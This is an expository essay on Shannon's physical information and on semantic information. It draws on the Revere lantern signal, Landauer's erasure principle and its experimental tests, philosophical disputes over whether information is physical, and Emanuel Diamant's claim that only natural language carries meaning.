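# Physical and Semantic Information, and Whether Meaning Needs a Natural Language

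## Bits, meanings and languages: the terms of the question

Physical information is information treated as a property of data or physical states, regardless of what they mean. Semantic information is information about something. A weather forecast carries semantic information about tomorrow's weather, which can be true or false. The same forecast stored on a disk also has physical information, which an engineer can measure without reading it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1948) showed how to measure physical information by leaving meaning out. People have disagreed ever since about what meaning adds, and part of that disagreement concerns language. Emanuel Diamant holds that mathematics or any other language can express physical information, but that only human natural language, the kind people grow up speaking or signing, can express semantic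 information. Other writers find meaning in logical formulas, in animal signals, or in whatever helps an organism stay alive.

### Two lanterns in a steeple

A signal code from the American Revolution can introduce most of the terms. In April 1775, colonists watching the British garrison in Boston expected it to march, and they wanted people outside the town to know which way it had gone. Revere recalled in *A Letter from Col. Paul Revere to the Corresponding Secretary* that he agreed on the signal the Sunday before the march with a Colonel Conant and some others in Charlestown, across the river. Two lanterns in the North Church steeple would mean the British had left "by Water", and one lantern would mean they had left by land. According to Old North Church's *Why is Old North famous?* (2020), the sexton, Robert Newman, and a vestryman, John Pulling, climbed the steeple on the night of 18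 April and held up two lanterns for about a minute. Conant's party saw the lanterns.

Most people know the code as "one if by land, two if by sea", from Longfellow's poem of 1860. Old North Church's *Interpreting Longfellow's "Paul Revere's Ride"* points out that Longfellow turned a signal from Revere into a signal to Revere. Philosophers who use the example generally keep Longfellow's version, with the sexton as sender and Revere as receiver, which does not change the logic.

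Suppose that Conant, before he looks up, thinks land and sea equally likely. Shannon's measure of his uncertainty is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about which of several possible messages will come:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of message $i$. With two messages at probability 1/2 each,

$$H = -\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12\right) = 1 \text{ bit.}$$

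Now suppose Conant has good reason to expect the sea route and gives the land route a probability of only 1/8. Then

$$H = -\left(\tfrac18\log_2\tfrac18 + \tfrac78\log_2\tfrac78\right) \approx 0.375 + 0.169 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits.}$$

A single lantern would now be a surprise and carry 3 bits, but Conant would see it only one time in eight. The other seven times he would see the two lanterns he expected, which carry about 0.19 bits. The average is therefore lower than for an even chance. If he were certain of the route, it would be zero.

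Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and gives the same total when someone splits one choice into two successive ones. David Lewis's version of the lantern story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes, illustrates the last requirement. It includes a third state, in which the troops stay home and the steeple stays dark. Suppose the troops are equally likely to march or stay home, and equally likely to take either route if they march. The three probabilities are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. In two steps, there is 1 bit for whether they march and, half the time, 1 more bit for the route, which also averages 1.5 bits.

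So the same two lanterns belong to a 1-bit situation or a 1.5-bit situation depending on what else might have happened. The mathematician Warren Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, who set out Shannon's theory for general readers, put this by saying that information in this sense concerns what you could say more than what you do say. His example is a choice between two messages, one of them the whole text of the King James Bible and the other the word "Yes". If the sender is equally free to choose either, the situation carries one bit. (Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, does attach to a single message, but it takes no account of meaning either.)

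Entropy describes one source. Describing how well the lanterns track the troops takes a second quantity, which Shannon wrote as $H(x) - H_y(x)$ and which is now called mutual information. It is the uncertainty about $x$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $y$ is known. If the sexton never errs and Conant sees clearly, no uncertainty remains, and the lanterns carry the full 1 bit about the route. Shannon's example is a channel that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. It delivers 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. By the same arithmetic, a steeple that shows the wrong number of lanterns one night in a hundred carries about 0.92 bits. A sexton who hung two lanterns every night, whatever the troops did, would convey nothing, a case that Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) also discuss in *Communication and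 Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. Syntactic information is the usual name for this amount of statistical correlation between two systems, whatever the correlation means.

### What the bits leave out

Suppose Revere and Conant had agreed on the opposite code, with two lanterns for land and one for water. Every figure above would stay the same, and the signal would be just as useful, but the two lanterns shown on 18 April would have meant land. If both sides swap the signals in this way, everyone does exactly as well as before. In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) argues that this symmetry makes the meaning of such signals conventional.

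Suppose the code is swapped on one side only, so that Newman hangs lanterns by the agreed code while Conant, misremembering, reads them by the reversed one. The lanterns still carry 1 bit about the route. Conant's preparations are still perfectly correlated with the lanterns, so they also carry 1 bit about the route, but he always prepares for the wrong one. Skyrms notes that the quantity of information in a signal can be at its maximum in this situation, and that it is more natural to call the result a failure of transmission, or perhaps misinformation.

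Shannon granted that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things or correspond to them under some system. He called these semantic aspects "irrelevant to the engineering problem" because the designer of a telegraph doesn't know which message people will send, so the line has to work for all of them. This limits the scope of his theory but leaves open whether another theory could measure meaning.

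Weaver sorted the problems of communication into three levels, all of which apply to the lanterns. Level A is accuracy, or whether Conant's party saw two lights and not one. Level B is meaning, or whether they took two lights to stand for the water route. Level C is effect, or whether they then did what Revere wanted. The evidence for success is good at the first two levels and mixed at the third. The Charlestown men sent off a rider, but Revere himself had crossed the river and found a horse by about eleven that night, and *Shedding Light on the Lanterns Debate* (2018), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, concludes that hanging the lanterns probably had no effect on history.

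Weaver suspected that the levels were less separate than they look, and that Shannon's theory of level A was to a significant degree a theory of B and C too. He was plainly right that any limit at level A also limits the others, since no meaning gets across if fog hides the steeple. The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the one-sided swap, where accuracy is perfect and understanding fails completely. Weaver proposed adding a "semantic receiver" and "semantic noise" to Shannon's diagram, but he gave no way of measuring either.

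Mutual information is symmetrical, so one thing it lacks is the direction that meaning has. The route of the troops carries exactly as much information about the lanterns as the lanterns carry about the route, but the lanterns were about the troops and not the reverse. Smoke and fire, the stock example of a correlation that people can exploit, also carry the same number of bits about each other, and an observer who sees either one can expect the other.

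A correlation can be strong or weak, but it also can't be false. If Newman had shown one lantern by mistake, that signal would have been wrong, while the correlation between lanterns and routes would have been slightly weaker over the long run. Revere's letter contains a real case of a false report. In the early hours of 19 April, an elderly man came in at Lexington with word that a traveller from Boston had reported no British troops on the way. Soon afterwards, Revere looked out from an upstairs room and saw them very near, on the march. The report was about the troops, and everybody understood it, but it was false. The content of a sign or thought is what it represents, and misrepresentation occurs when that content is false. A theory of meaning has to allow for misrepresentation, which is difficult for theories built on correlation alone, because if a sign meant whatever it correlated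 with, a mistaken sign would have a more complicated meaning instead of a false one.

Whether a false report counts as information is a separate dispute. The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data, which would exclude the Lexington rumour. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap include false sentences in their 1952 theory, which rates a sentence as more informative the less likely it is to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives an example of why the choice is awkward. If exactly 200 guests are coming, a caterer is better served by the false estimate "201" than by the true one "between 100 and 200". Ordinary usage doesn't settle the question. People accept that anyone who has the information that something is so knows that it is so, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia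 of Philosophy's *Information* observes, they also talk of secret services spreading false information. For questions about language it is simpler to let semantic information be true or false, since a false report needs content as much as a true one does.

### Languages, codes and the language one explains them in

A natural language is one that people acquire and use in a community. English, German and Chinese are examples, and so is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which has no spoken form. A formal language is a system of symbols with explicit rules for combining them. Monadic predicate logic, which Bar-Hillel and Carnap used, has names for things, letters for properties that a thing can have by itself, and connectives such as "and" and "not". In this language, $W(b)$ is a proper sentence but $(Wb$ is not. $W(b)$ is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns things and properties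 to the symbols. If $b$ stands for the British column and $W$ for the property of having left by water, the sentence is true on the night of 18 April.

A code is a rule that pairs signs with something else. Telegraph code pairs letters with other signs, made of dots and dashes, and uses a single dot for E because E is so common in English. A telegram in dots and dashes has whatever meaning the English text had. The lantern code pairs lanterns directly with states of the world, without any text in between.

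The lantern code lacks syntax. On Planer and Godfrey-Smith's analysis, a code has syntax when its signs share parts whose order matters and a general rule leads from the arrangement of those parts to the meaning. Binary numerals and English sentences both have syntax. In binary, 101 is five and 110 is six, and anyone who knows the rule can read a numeral they have never seen. Three lanterns in the steeple would have meant nothing to Conant, because the agreement covered one and two and gave him no rule for other numbers.

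A metalanguage is a language used to talk about a language or code and explain what its signs mean. In Revere's sentence about the lanterns, English is the metalanguage for the lantern code. English can also be its own metalanguage, as in any English dictionary.

### Having, stating and fixing

The question of whether meaning needs a natural language combines three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

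The *having* question is whether a creature must have a natural language to have meaningful states. The lantern example doesn't answer it, because everyone involved spoke English. The relevant cases are animals, infants, and adults who have lost their language. Suppose a bird calls more loudly the closer a hawk is, and its neighbours respond to the loudness. Planer and Godfrey-Smith count this as a working sign system, and they take a simple alarm call to have a content something like *danger here now*. A sceptic will reply that the English gloss is the biologist's and that the birds have only a useful correlation. The two sides disagree about whether coordinating behaviour with the world is enough for meaning, or whether meaning requires something only speakers have.

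The *stating* question is whether one can state every meaning outside natural language. One could state only two things in the lantern code, but this proves little, because one can state more in a richer notation. The same letter contains harder examples. Revere writes that he had doubted whether Dr Church, a colleague he came to distrust, was "a real Whig". A logician can write $R(c)$, with $R$ standing for being a real Whig and $c$ for Church. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this formula states the thought in logic or only abbreviates an English sentence on which it still depends for its meaning.

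This raises the *fixing* question of whether other symbols get their meaning only through explanation in natural language. The lantern example seems to support that view. Before the lights could mean anything to Conant, Revere had to talk to him, and on the night Revere had to ask a friend, in words, to make the signal.

But natural language can't have got its own meaning by explicit agreement. Bertrand Russell joked in 1921 that one can hardly imagine a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow, and W. V. Quine later asked what a convention could be when nobody was yet able to convene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records both remarks. Weaver met a related problem from the engineering side. If one person doubts that another has understood, more talk can never completely settle the matter, since the reply "Certainly, I do" may come from someone who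 misunderstood the question. He answered that explanations rest on words people have already made clear "by operational means", through what they do with them, and he thought the word for "yes" in any language would not take long to establish this way. Skyrms goes further and argues that signals can acquire meaning through evolution or trial-and-error learning in creatures with no prior language.

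Laboratory studies in which people develop signalling conventions without explicit agreement support the same conclusion, though less strongly than they may seem to, because the participants already had a language. Someone who thinks natural language is special can accept the whole regress argument by holding that English gets its meaning from use, and that every other system of symbols gets its meaning from English or a language like it. Refuting this view would require signs outside natural language that came to mean something without any speaker explaining them.

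## What physicists call information

The thickness of a tree's rings varies with the severity of past winters, and it did so long before anyone could explain why. We can naturally say that the rings hold information about those winters. Some physicists add that information is physical, by which they can mean at least three things.

By "information," physicists may mean correlation between physical systems. The thickness of a tree's rings correlates with how cold the winters were, much as the number of lanterns in Paul Revere's signal correlated with the British troops' route. Mutual information measures the strength of such correlations. Nobody in the debate doubts that they exist.

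They may mean the entropy of a physical state. The molecules of a gas at a given temperature and volume could have a vast number of arrangements, and thermodynamic entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over them:

$$S = -k\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of arrangement $i$, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. Apart from the unit, this is Shannon's formula, and one bit corresponds to $k \ln 2$. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on information treats the velocities of particles in a gas and the probabilities of messages as fundamentally different phenomena that happen to have the same mathematics.

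Or they may mean that information is itself a physical thing, as real as energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer made this claim famous, and the main evidence for it is his argument that destroying information produces heat. (Emanuel Diamant's "physical information" is different again: he means a description of the structures in a set of data.)

### Szilard's engine

Landauer's argument bears on an old puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics. The law says that the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, so no machine can run in a cycle whose only effect is to turn heat from a single source into work. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that watches the molecules in two chambers and opens a trapdoor between them to let the fast ones collect on one side. The demon would create a temperature difference that could drive an engine, without doing any work.

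In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a cylinder whose surroundings have a steady temperature $T$. His engine works like this:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the cylinder. The molecule is now on the left or on the right.
2. Find out which side it is on.
3. If it is on the left, let the partition slide to the right like a piston, and attach a weight so that the movement lifts it. If it is on the right, attach the weight the other way round.
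4. Let the molecule push the piston slowly to the end of the cylinder. It loses energy to the piston, but gains the same amount as heat from the walls.
5. Take the piston out. The molecule has the whole cylinder again, as it did at the start.

A gas of one molecule obeys the ordinary gas law, $PV = kT$, so the average work from step 4 is

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{V'}\,dV' = kT \ln 2.$$

The weight has risen, the surroundings have lost $kT \ln 2$ of heat and therefore $k \ln 2$ of entropy, and the cylinder has returned to its initial state. There must be a compensating increase in entropy somewhere, or the engine could run forever on heat from the room.

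Szilard argued that acquiring the information in step 2 produces entropy. Charles Bennett, a physicist who worked on the theory of computation, later argued that one could in principle measure the molecule's position without producing entropy, and that the entropy is produced afterwards, when the record of the measurement is erased. Whatever controls the engine has to record "left" or "right". At the end of step 5 the cylinder has returned to its first state but the record has not, so the record has to be erased to complete the cycle.

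### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961, Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that computers inevitably perform functions whose inputs cannot be worked out from their outputs, and that each one generates heat of the order of $kT$. The logical operation AND is one example, since an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The simplest example is erasing a bit of memory by resetting it to 0, since the old value could have been 0 or 1.

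The usual derivation pictures a memory as a particle in one of two equal wells, with a barrier between them. The left well stands for 0 and the right for 1. If both are equally likely, the entropy of the memory is $k \ln 2$. After a reset to 0 there is only one possibility, so this entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least $k \ln 2$, which they do by absorbing at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. At 300 K, about room temperature,

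$$kT\ln 2 = 1.38\times10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}.$$

Erasing a terabyte at this price would release about $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ joules.

Discarding information requires a minimum amount of energy, but computing itself does not. Landauer stressed in his 1991 article *Information is Physical* that a computer has no unavoidable energy consumption per step. Bennett had shown in 1973 how a machine could avoid the energy use associated with discarding information by keeping a record of what it would otherwise discard.

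The minimum heat released by erasing a bit depends partly on the physical states that hold it, so it is not always $kT \ln 2$. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with two unequal wells in which an erasure could take less work than that. Suppose the wells are equally deep, but the one for 0 gives the particle twice as much room. A reset to 0 then removes one bit of uncertainty about which well the particle is in, but on average leaves it more room to move within its well. The two effects partly cancel, so the entropy of the memory falls by only half of $k \ln 2$.

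### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested Landauer's principle for about fifty years. According to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), tests became possible partly through a method that uses a particle's path and the forces on it to calculate the heat it gives off, without a thermometer.

A group in Lyon reported the first test in 2012. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto give the full account in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). Their memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating two wells. At full laser power, the bead would typically have stayed in its well for about 3,000 seconds before jumping to the other by chance. To erase the bit, the group dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the wells and cut the typical wait to about 10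 seconds. They then moved the whole cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the left well, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting, starting equally often from each well.

The bead released less heat on average when the erasure was slower. A curve fitted to the results levelled off at $0.72\,kT$, compared with a predicted $0.693\,kT$, with an uncertainty of about $0.15\,kT$ on each measurement. Single runs varied widely, and in some the bead absorbed heat because random knocks from the water pushed it the right way. The bound therefore applies to the average heat over many runs.

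The group got this result by averaging only the successful runs, and they chose settings where at least 95% succeeded. They also did not measure the heat from dimming and brightening the laser, which their simulations suggested was small.

Later experiments show when erasing a memory takes more work than the bound. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny vibrating cantilever whose tip bent one way for 0 and the other for 1. Slow erasures came close to the bound, with an excess inversely proportional to the time taken. An erasure that finishes within about two swings of the cantilever leaves no time for heat to escape, so it resembles suddenly squeezing the system into half its space. This takes about $kT$ of work on average, instead of $kT \ln 2$, plus the work of moving the potential wells.

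Erasing a bit in ordinary computer memory releases more heat than Landauer's limit, however slowly it is done. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) found this in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* by counting single electrons in a silicon memory cell at room temperature. The heat also grew as they required fewer errors. This happens because such a cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, which has only one equilibrium charge at any given voltage. The stored charge is never at equilibrium, so its energy escapes as heat as soon as the erasure begins, whatever the speed.

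### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton accepts that erasure increases entropy but denies that information explains why. In *Eaters of the lotus*, Norton (2005) traced the increase to one way of erasing, in which the particle first spreads irreversibly over both wells, and held that nobody had shown this step to be necessary. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, Norton (2025) derives a minimum increase of $k \ln 2$ for cases where one fixed procedure has to work on either state and leave the surroundings the same either way. The reset state then needs enough room for everything that could have come from the left or the right, which at least doubles its size, whatever anyone knows about the starting position.

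Norton objects to the first step of the usual derivation, which assigns the memory $k \ln 2$ of entropy because we do not know which well the particle is in. In Szilard's cylinder, the molecule is on one side of the partition, and it has no more room to move just because we don't know which side. If the divided cylinder already had the entropy of the open one, he argues, nothing would drive the molecule to spread out when the partition was removed, yet it does.

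He also argues that no real erasure can get near the bound. At molecular scale any process can run backwards by chance, and the odds that it has stayed complete depend on the entropy it has created:

$$\frac{P_{\text{done}}}{P_{\text{undone}}} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

Creating $k \ln 2$ of entropy gives odds of only 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 require about $3k$, more than four times as much.

Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, had replied to an earlier version of this second argument. He proves a form of Landauer's principle that allows for fluctuations by dealing in averages throughout. If one procedure erases two distinguishable states, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the average amounts of entropy it creates for each, then

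$$e^{-\delta_1/k} + e^{-\delta_2/k} \le 1.$$

If a procedure creates the same amount of entropy from either of two starting states, that amount is at least $k \ln 2$. It can create less than that from one state only by creating more than that from the other. For example, removing a partition three-quarters of the way along a cylinder containing one molecule creates about $0.29k$ of entropy if the molecule was in the larger part and $1.39k$ if it was in the smaller.

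Myrvold then argues that fluctuations need not add to these losses. He considers a particle in a box and an electric field that pushes it towards one end. Raising the field takes work, and lowering it gives work back. The amounts vary from run to run, but the operator can make the average loss as small as desired by changing the field slowly enough.

Myrvold and Norton disagree largely about which entropy to count. Myrvold treats the field as something an operator sets from outside, and leaves out the entropy created in producing and timing it. Norton treats the memory and its surroundings as a closed whole with no outside operator, so the process must itself create the entropy that drives it forward. The bead experiment supports Myrvold if entropy is counted his way. By Bérut and colleagues' fitted curve, a 20-second erasure released about $1.1\,kT$ on average and succeeded at least 95%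 of the time, whereas Norton's formula gives a minimum of about $3\,kT$. But they counted only the heat from the bead. A 15-milliwatt laser emits 0.3 joules in 20 seconds, around $10^{20}$ times that heat, so the apparatus as a whole was far above the bound.

Norton and John Earman also objected that if Landauer's principle rests on the second law, it cannot explain why Maxwell's demon fails to break that law. Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* (2003), called this the objection of greatest merit. Myrvold partly answers it by deriving an averaged second law from statistical mechanics rather than assuming it, but he still has to assume that the heat baths start out uncorrelated with the memory.

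### Is information itself a physical thing?

Landauer took the bound, if it holds, as a sign that information in general is physical. In 1996 he wrote that information is "always tied to a physical representation", such as a charge or a mark on paper, so the laws of physics limit what anyone can do with it.

The last step is weak. *The Relation Between Shannon Information and Semantic Information* (Weststeijn, 2022) distinguishes being physical from needing a physical carrier. A novel always needs paper, a screen or someone's memory, but it is not made of any of them. A defender of Landauer can reply that the same $kT \ln 2$ applies to beads in water and to vibrating cantilevers, so it seems to depend on the bit and not the material. That is a fair point, but these devices also share a physical feature: each has two states of equal size that a single procedure merges into one. The figure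 changes when the states are unequal.

In *Quantum Information Theory and The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, the philosopher of physics Christopher Timpson (2004) argues that the slogan mistakes the grammar of "information", which is an abstract noun, like "truth", and need not name a thing or substance. He separates a type from its tokens. The two lanterns that hung in the steeple were tokens, made of metal and glass, while the signal "two lanterns" is a type. If another steeple had shown two lanterns that night, there would have been four lanterns but still only one signal. In Shannon's sense, a source transmits the type, and Timpson thinks it is a category mistake to call a type a physical entity because its tokens are physical.

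He also argues that the slogan "information is physical" is either unsupported or trivial. If "information" has its everyday sense, connected with knowledge and meaning, the slogan is a bold philosophical claim that meaning reduces to physics, and no result in quantum computing or thermodynamics supports it. If "information" has Shannon's technical sense, the slogan means only that a physically defined quantity is physical.

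Timpson moves too quickly from "not a concrete thing" to "not physical". Weststeijn reports that Olimpia Lombardi and her colleagues think something abstract can still be physical, in the sense that physics describes it, and gives gravity as an example. Timpson is also too dismissive in the second half of the dilemma, since nobody could have worked out from Shannon's definition that a quantity of bits would set a minimum amount of heat. He can accept both points and keep most of his position. He allows that the slogan may be good advice about method, as a reminder that computers are physical objects. His main claim is that the slogan does not reveal a new kind of stuff, and the experiments provide no evidence against it.

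John Searle, a philosopher of mind, raises a different doubt. He holds that the information in a tree or a computer exists only relative to an observer, much as a banknote is money only because people treat it as money. On this view, a tree's rings and a circuit's voltages exist independently of us. The rings become information about the tree's age when somebody who knows how trees grow counts them, and the voltages become symbols because people designed and use them that way.

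Timpson reaches a similar conclusion about trees. Correlations allow someone to infer past winters from the rings, and he thinks only the possibility of this inference entitles us to speak of information "about" winters. He extends the point to the brain. Cells in the visual cortex respond to particular features of a scene, so a neurophysiologist can infer from them what a person is looking at. But the person does not see by making that inference. If seeing consisted of something inside the head reading the cells, we would have to explain how that inner reader sees.

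Searle's argument is weakest where it moves from "informs someone only if someone uses it" to "is not there without an observer". The rings were correlated with the winters before there were any foresters. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory on this point, in which organisms evolved to use information that already existed. He wrote, "In the beginning there was information. The word came later." Searle can answer that Dretske is only calling a correlation "information". Much of this dispute is about a word, but the question about the birds' hawk alarm remains: does a correlation that guides behaviour have meaning for that reason alone?

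Searle's argument is stronger for computers. In their memory cell, Shimizu and colleagues counted any charge of one or more extra electrons as 1 and anything less as 0. The electrons would have behaved the same if the group had chosen a different threshold, but the number of bits in the cell could have been different. Still, not everything about a memory depends on what an observer knows. In the Lyon experiment, the physicists knew where the bead started on every run. This knowledge did not bring the average heat below the bound, because the erasure procedure did not use it.

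### A true record and a false one

Suppose two clerks in 1775 each had a one-bit memory like the one in Lyon, and each recorded the British route by putting the bead in the right-hand well. The first clerk used the right well for water and the left for land, and the second did the reverse. On the night of 18 April, the first memory would have held a true report and the second a false one. The two beads could have had the same position, energy and entropy, and one procedure would have erased either of them with the same average work.

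Measuring the beads could not reveal which report was false, because that depends on the clerks' rules and on what the troops did. The example does not rule out a physical explanation of meaning, since clerks and troops are physical too. Timpson considers it unsettled whether such an explanation can succeed, but it would have to cover more than the memory. The physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, for instance, study how a system's correlations with its surroundings help it keep existing.

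## The thesis that only natural language carries semantic information

What the two clerks' beads recorded depended on the clerks' rules. Emanuel Diamant, an Israeli engineer, came to a similar but stronger view while trying to make computers understand photographs. He holds that meaning belongs to the people who observe data, not to the data itself, and that they can express it only in natural language.

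The thesis is one engineer's proposal, with a small following. Diamant (2013), in *When You Talk About "Information Processing"*, traces it to the early 1980s, when he began designing security systems that depended on cameras. In *Some considerations on how the human brain must be arranged*, Diamant (2010) recalls that conferences rejected twelve of the thirteen papers he submitted in 2006, one on the ground that it was philosophical. He adds that nobody responded when he later published his scheme for a thinking machine. In his 2017 talk *Does Wu Kun's Philosophy of Information define what is Information?*, he told an audience of philosophers that he was an engineer, not a philosopher.

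### Kolmogorov's shortest programs

Diamant starts from a branch of mathematics that measures the information in a single object, which Shannon's entropy can't do. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a paper from 1965, asked how much information *War and Peace* contains, and doubted that anyone could sensibly assign probabilities to a set of "possible novels". He proposed to measure the length of the shortest program that produces the text:

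$$K(x) = \min\{\,l(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $x$ is a string of binary digits, $p$ is a program, $l(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the computer that runs it. $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give some simple examples. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, since a short program can print "1" 10,000 times, and the number 10,000 takes only 14 binary digits. A short program can also print the digits of $\pi$, although they look random. A string of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

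The choice of programming language makes little difference to the complexity of long strings. A computer that runs only LISP can run a short Java program for $x$ with a Java translator written in LISP in front of it, and the translator adds the same number of bits whatever $x$ is. So complexity is a property of the string, up to a constant, although the text of the shortest program varies between languages.

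English can't serve as the language of description because it allows paradoxes. For example, the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" should pick out a number, because there are infinitely many numbers and only finitely many phrases that short. But the phrase itself describes that number in eleven words. This is a version of the Richard-Berry paradox, and Grünwald and Vitányi avoid it by allowing only descriptions that a person or machine could carry out mechanically.

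Within the restricted theory, the paradox becomes a proof that no program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits.

### What Diamant takes from Kolmogorov

Diamant defines information as "a linguistic description of structures observable in a given data set". Diamant (2015), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this definition to Kolmogorov. Diamant (2016), in *Computational Intelligence*, more accurately calls it a slightly modified and extended version of Kolmogorov's, in his own words. Kolmogorov's paper contains no such definition. Loose readings of the paper are common, and DeDeo, in *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, remarks that few papers have been so badly misread by outsiders.

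The modification is large. In Kolmogorov's theory, descriptions are programs, and the length of the shortest one is a property of the object. Diamant identifies the information with the text of the description and allows that text to be in English. He needs English for semantic information, but Kolmogorov's theory gives no support for including it.

He also says that the theory prescribes an order, in which one describes the simplest and most general structure first and then adds detail. The 1965 paper sets no order, but Kolmogorov's later work comes closer. It describes a string in two parts: a set $S$ of strings that includes $x$, and the position of $x$ within that set. The second part takes about $\log_2 |S|$ bits. If $\alpha$ is the most bits one may spend on describing the set, the best one can do is

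$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

A string of 1,000 binary digits might have a 0 in every odd position and the result of a coin toss in every even one. With very few bits, one can describe it only as a string of 1,000 binary digits, and identifying it then takes another 1,000 bits. With a few more, one can add that every odd position holds a 0. That leaves $2^{500}$ possible strings, so identifying the right one takes another 500 bits. Using still more bits to narrow the set doesn't shorten the total description, because the remaining digits are random, but it does give a more detailed model, much as Diamant describes.

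Diamant takes his definition of information as a string of symbols literally. In his 2010 essay on the brain, he argues that nerve cells therefore cannot exchange information through electrical pulses, and he suggests that thoughts are copies of DNA-like strings kept in the cells' tiny outgrowths. He cites evidence that some brain cells signal to others without pulses, but this doesn't show that they send text.

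### Regions without names

Diamant began, like most of his colleagues, with the vision scientist David Marr's idea that edges carry most of the information in an image. His programs found many edges, but he could not assemble them into the outline of any object. He then decided to work from the whole image down to its details, much as television camera operators show a whole scene before zooming in.

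Diamant (2012), in *Let us first agree on what the term "semantics" means*, describes the resulting algorithm. Given an image of 640 by 640 pixels, for example, it replaces each block of four neighbouring pixels with one pixel of their average brightness, which gives an image of 320 by 320. After six such rounds the image is 10 by 10, or 100 pixels, which is about where Diamant stops. The program then divides this image into regions of similar brightness and labels them.

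The program then enlarges the map of regions to 20 by 20, gives each pixel the average brightness of its region, and compares the result with the real image at that size. Most pixels agree. The program corrects the rest, which lie along the borders of regions or belong to smaller regions that the averaging had hidden. It repeats this at each size until it reaches the original. Along the way it lists every region's size, centre and average brightness, and its relations to other regions, such as "at the left of" or "sub-part of".

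Diamant calls these descriptions physical information and says they are enough to rebuild each region reliably, as a Kolmogorov program rebuilds its string. But the listed properties would not be enough by themselves, because a disc and a square can have the same size, centre and brightness. One would also need the map of regions.

If someone could have photographed the North Church steeple on 18 April 1775, the program might have listed two small bright regions within a large dark one, but it would not have listed lanterns, a steeple or an army. Diamant reports being surprised that extracting physical information had not brought him closer to recognising what images show.

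He explains the failure by distinguishing two kinds of structure. Primary structures are groups of physically similar pixels, and mathematics can describe them. Secondary structures are groups of primary ones, such as the patches that people see together as a horse. He thinks that people form these by habit and agreement, without any physical rule, and that only natural language can describe them. He calls their description semantic information.

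On his account, a person's memory holds semantic information as stories. Each is arranged like a document, with a title at the top, then paragraphs, phrases and words, and below each word the physical features that go with it. When a new image has some of these features, they bring up the word. The neighbouring words confirm it or rule it out, and the whole phrase and story give it meaning. In the steeple example, two bright regions might bring up "lantern", but only an observer who knew the story of Revere's arrangement would understand that the British have left by water.

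Diamant is right that physical similarity does not settle what an object is or what to call it. A program that groups by brightness might join a white patch on a piebald horse to the snow behind it rather than to the black patch beside it. Kolmogorov's theory doesn't settle these questions either. Grünwald and Vitányi use "meaningful information" for the regular part of a string, as opposed to the noise. In their example, someone sending a picture of rain over a poor line can send only the indication that it shows rain and let the receiver scatter the drops at random. But the theory supplies only a set of similar pictures, and the word "rain" comes from the people explaining it. Several participants at a workshop they attended objected that algorithmic information lacks "aboutness" and so is not really information. Grünwald and Vitányi defend the name but agree that such information need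 not refer to anything in the outside world.

### The prediction about machines

In computer vision, the "semantic gap" is the difference between the features a program can measure in an image and the objects a person sees in it. Diamant (2010), in *Not only a lack of right definitions*, predicted that data processing would never close this gap, and called machine learning a delusion. He argued that the conventions that give data meaning exist only in observers' heads, so no program can extract them from the data. Later image and language models provide a test of his prediction.

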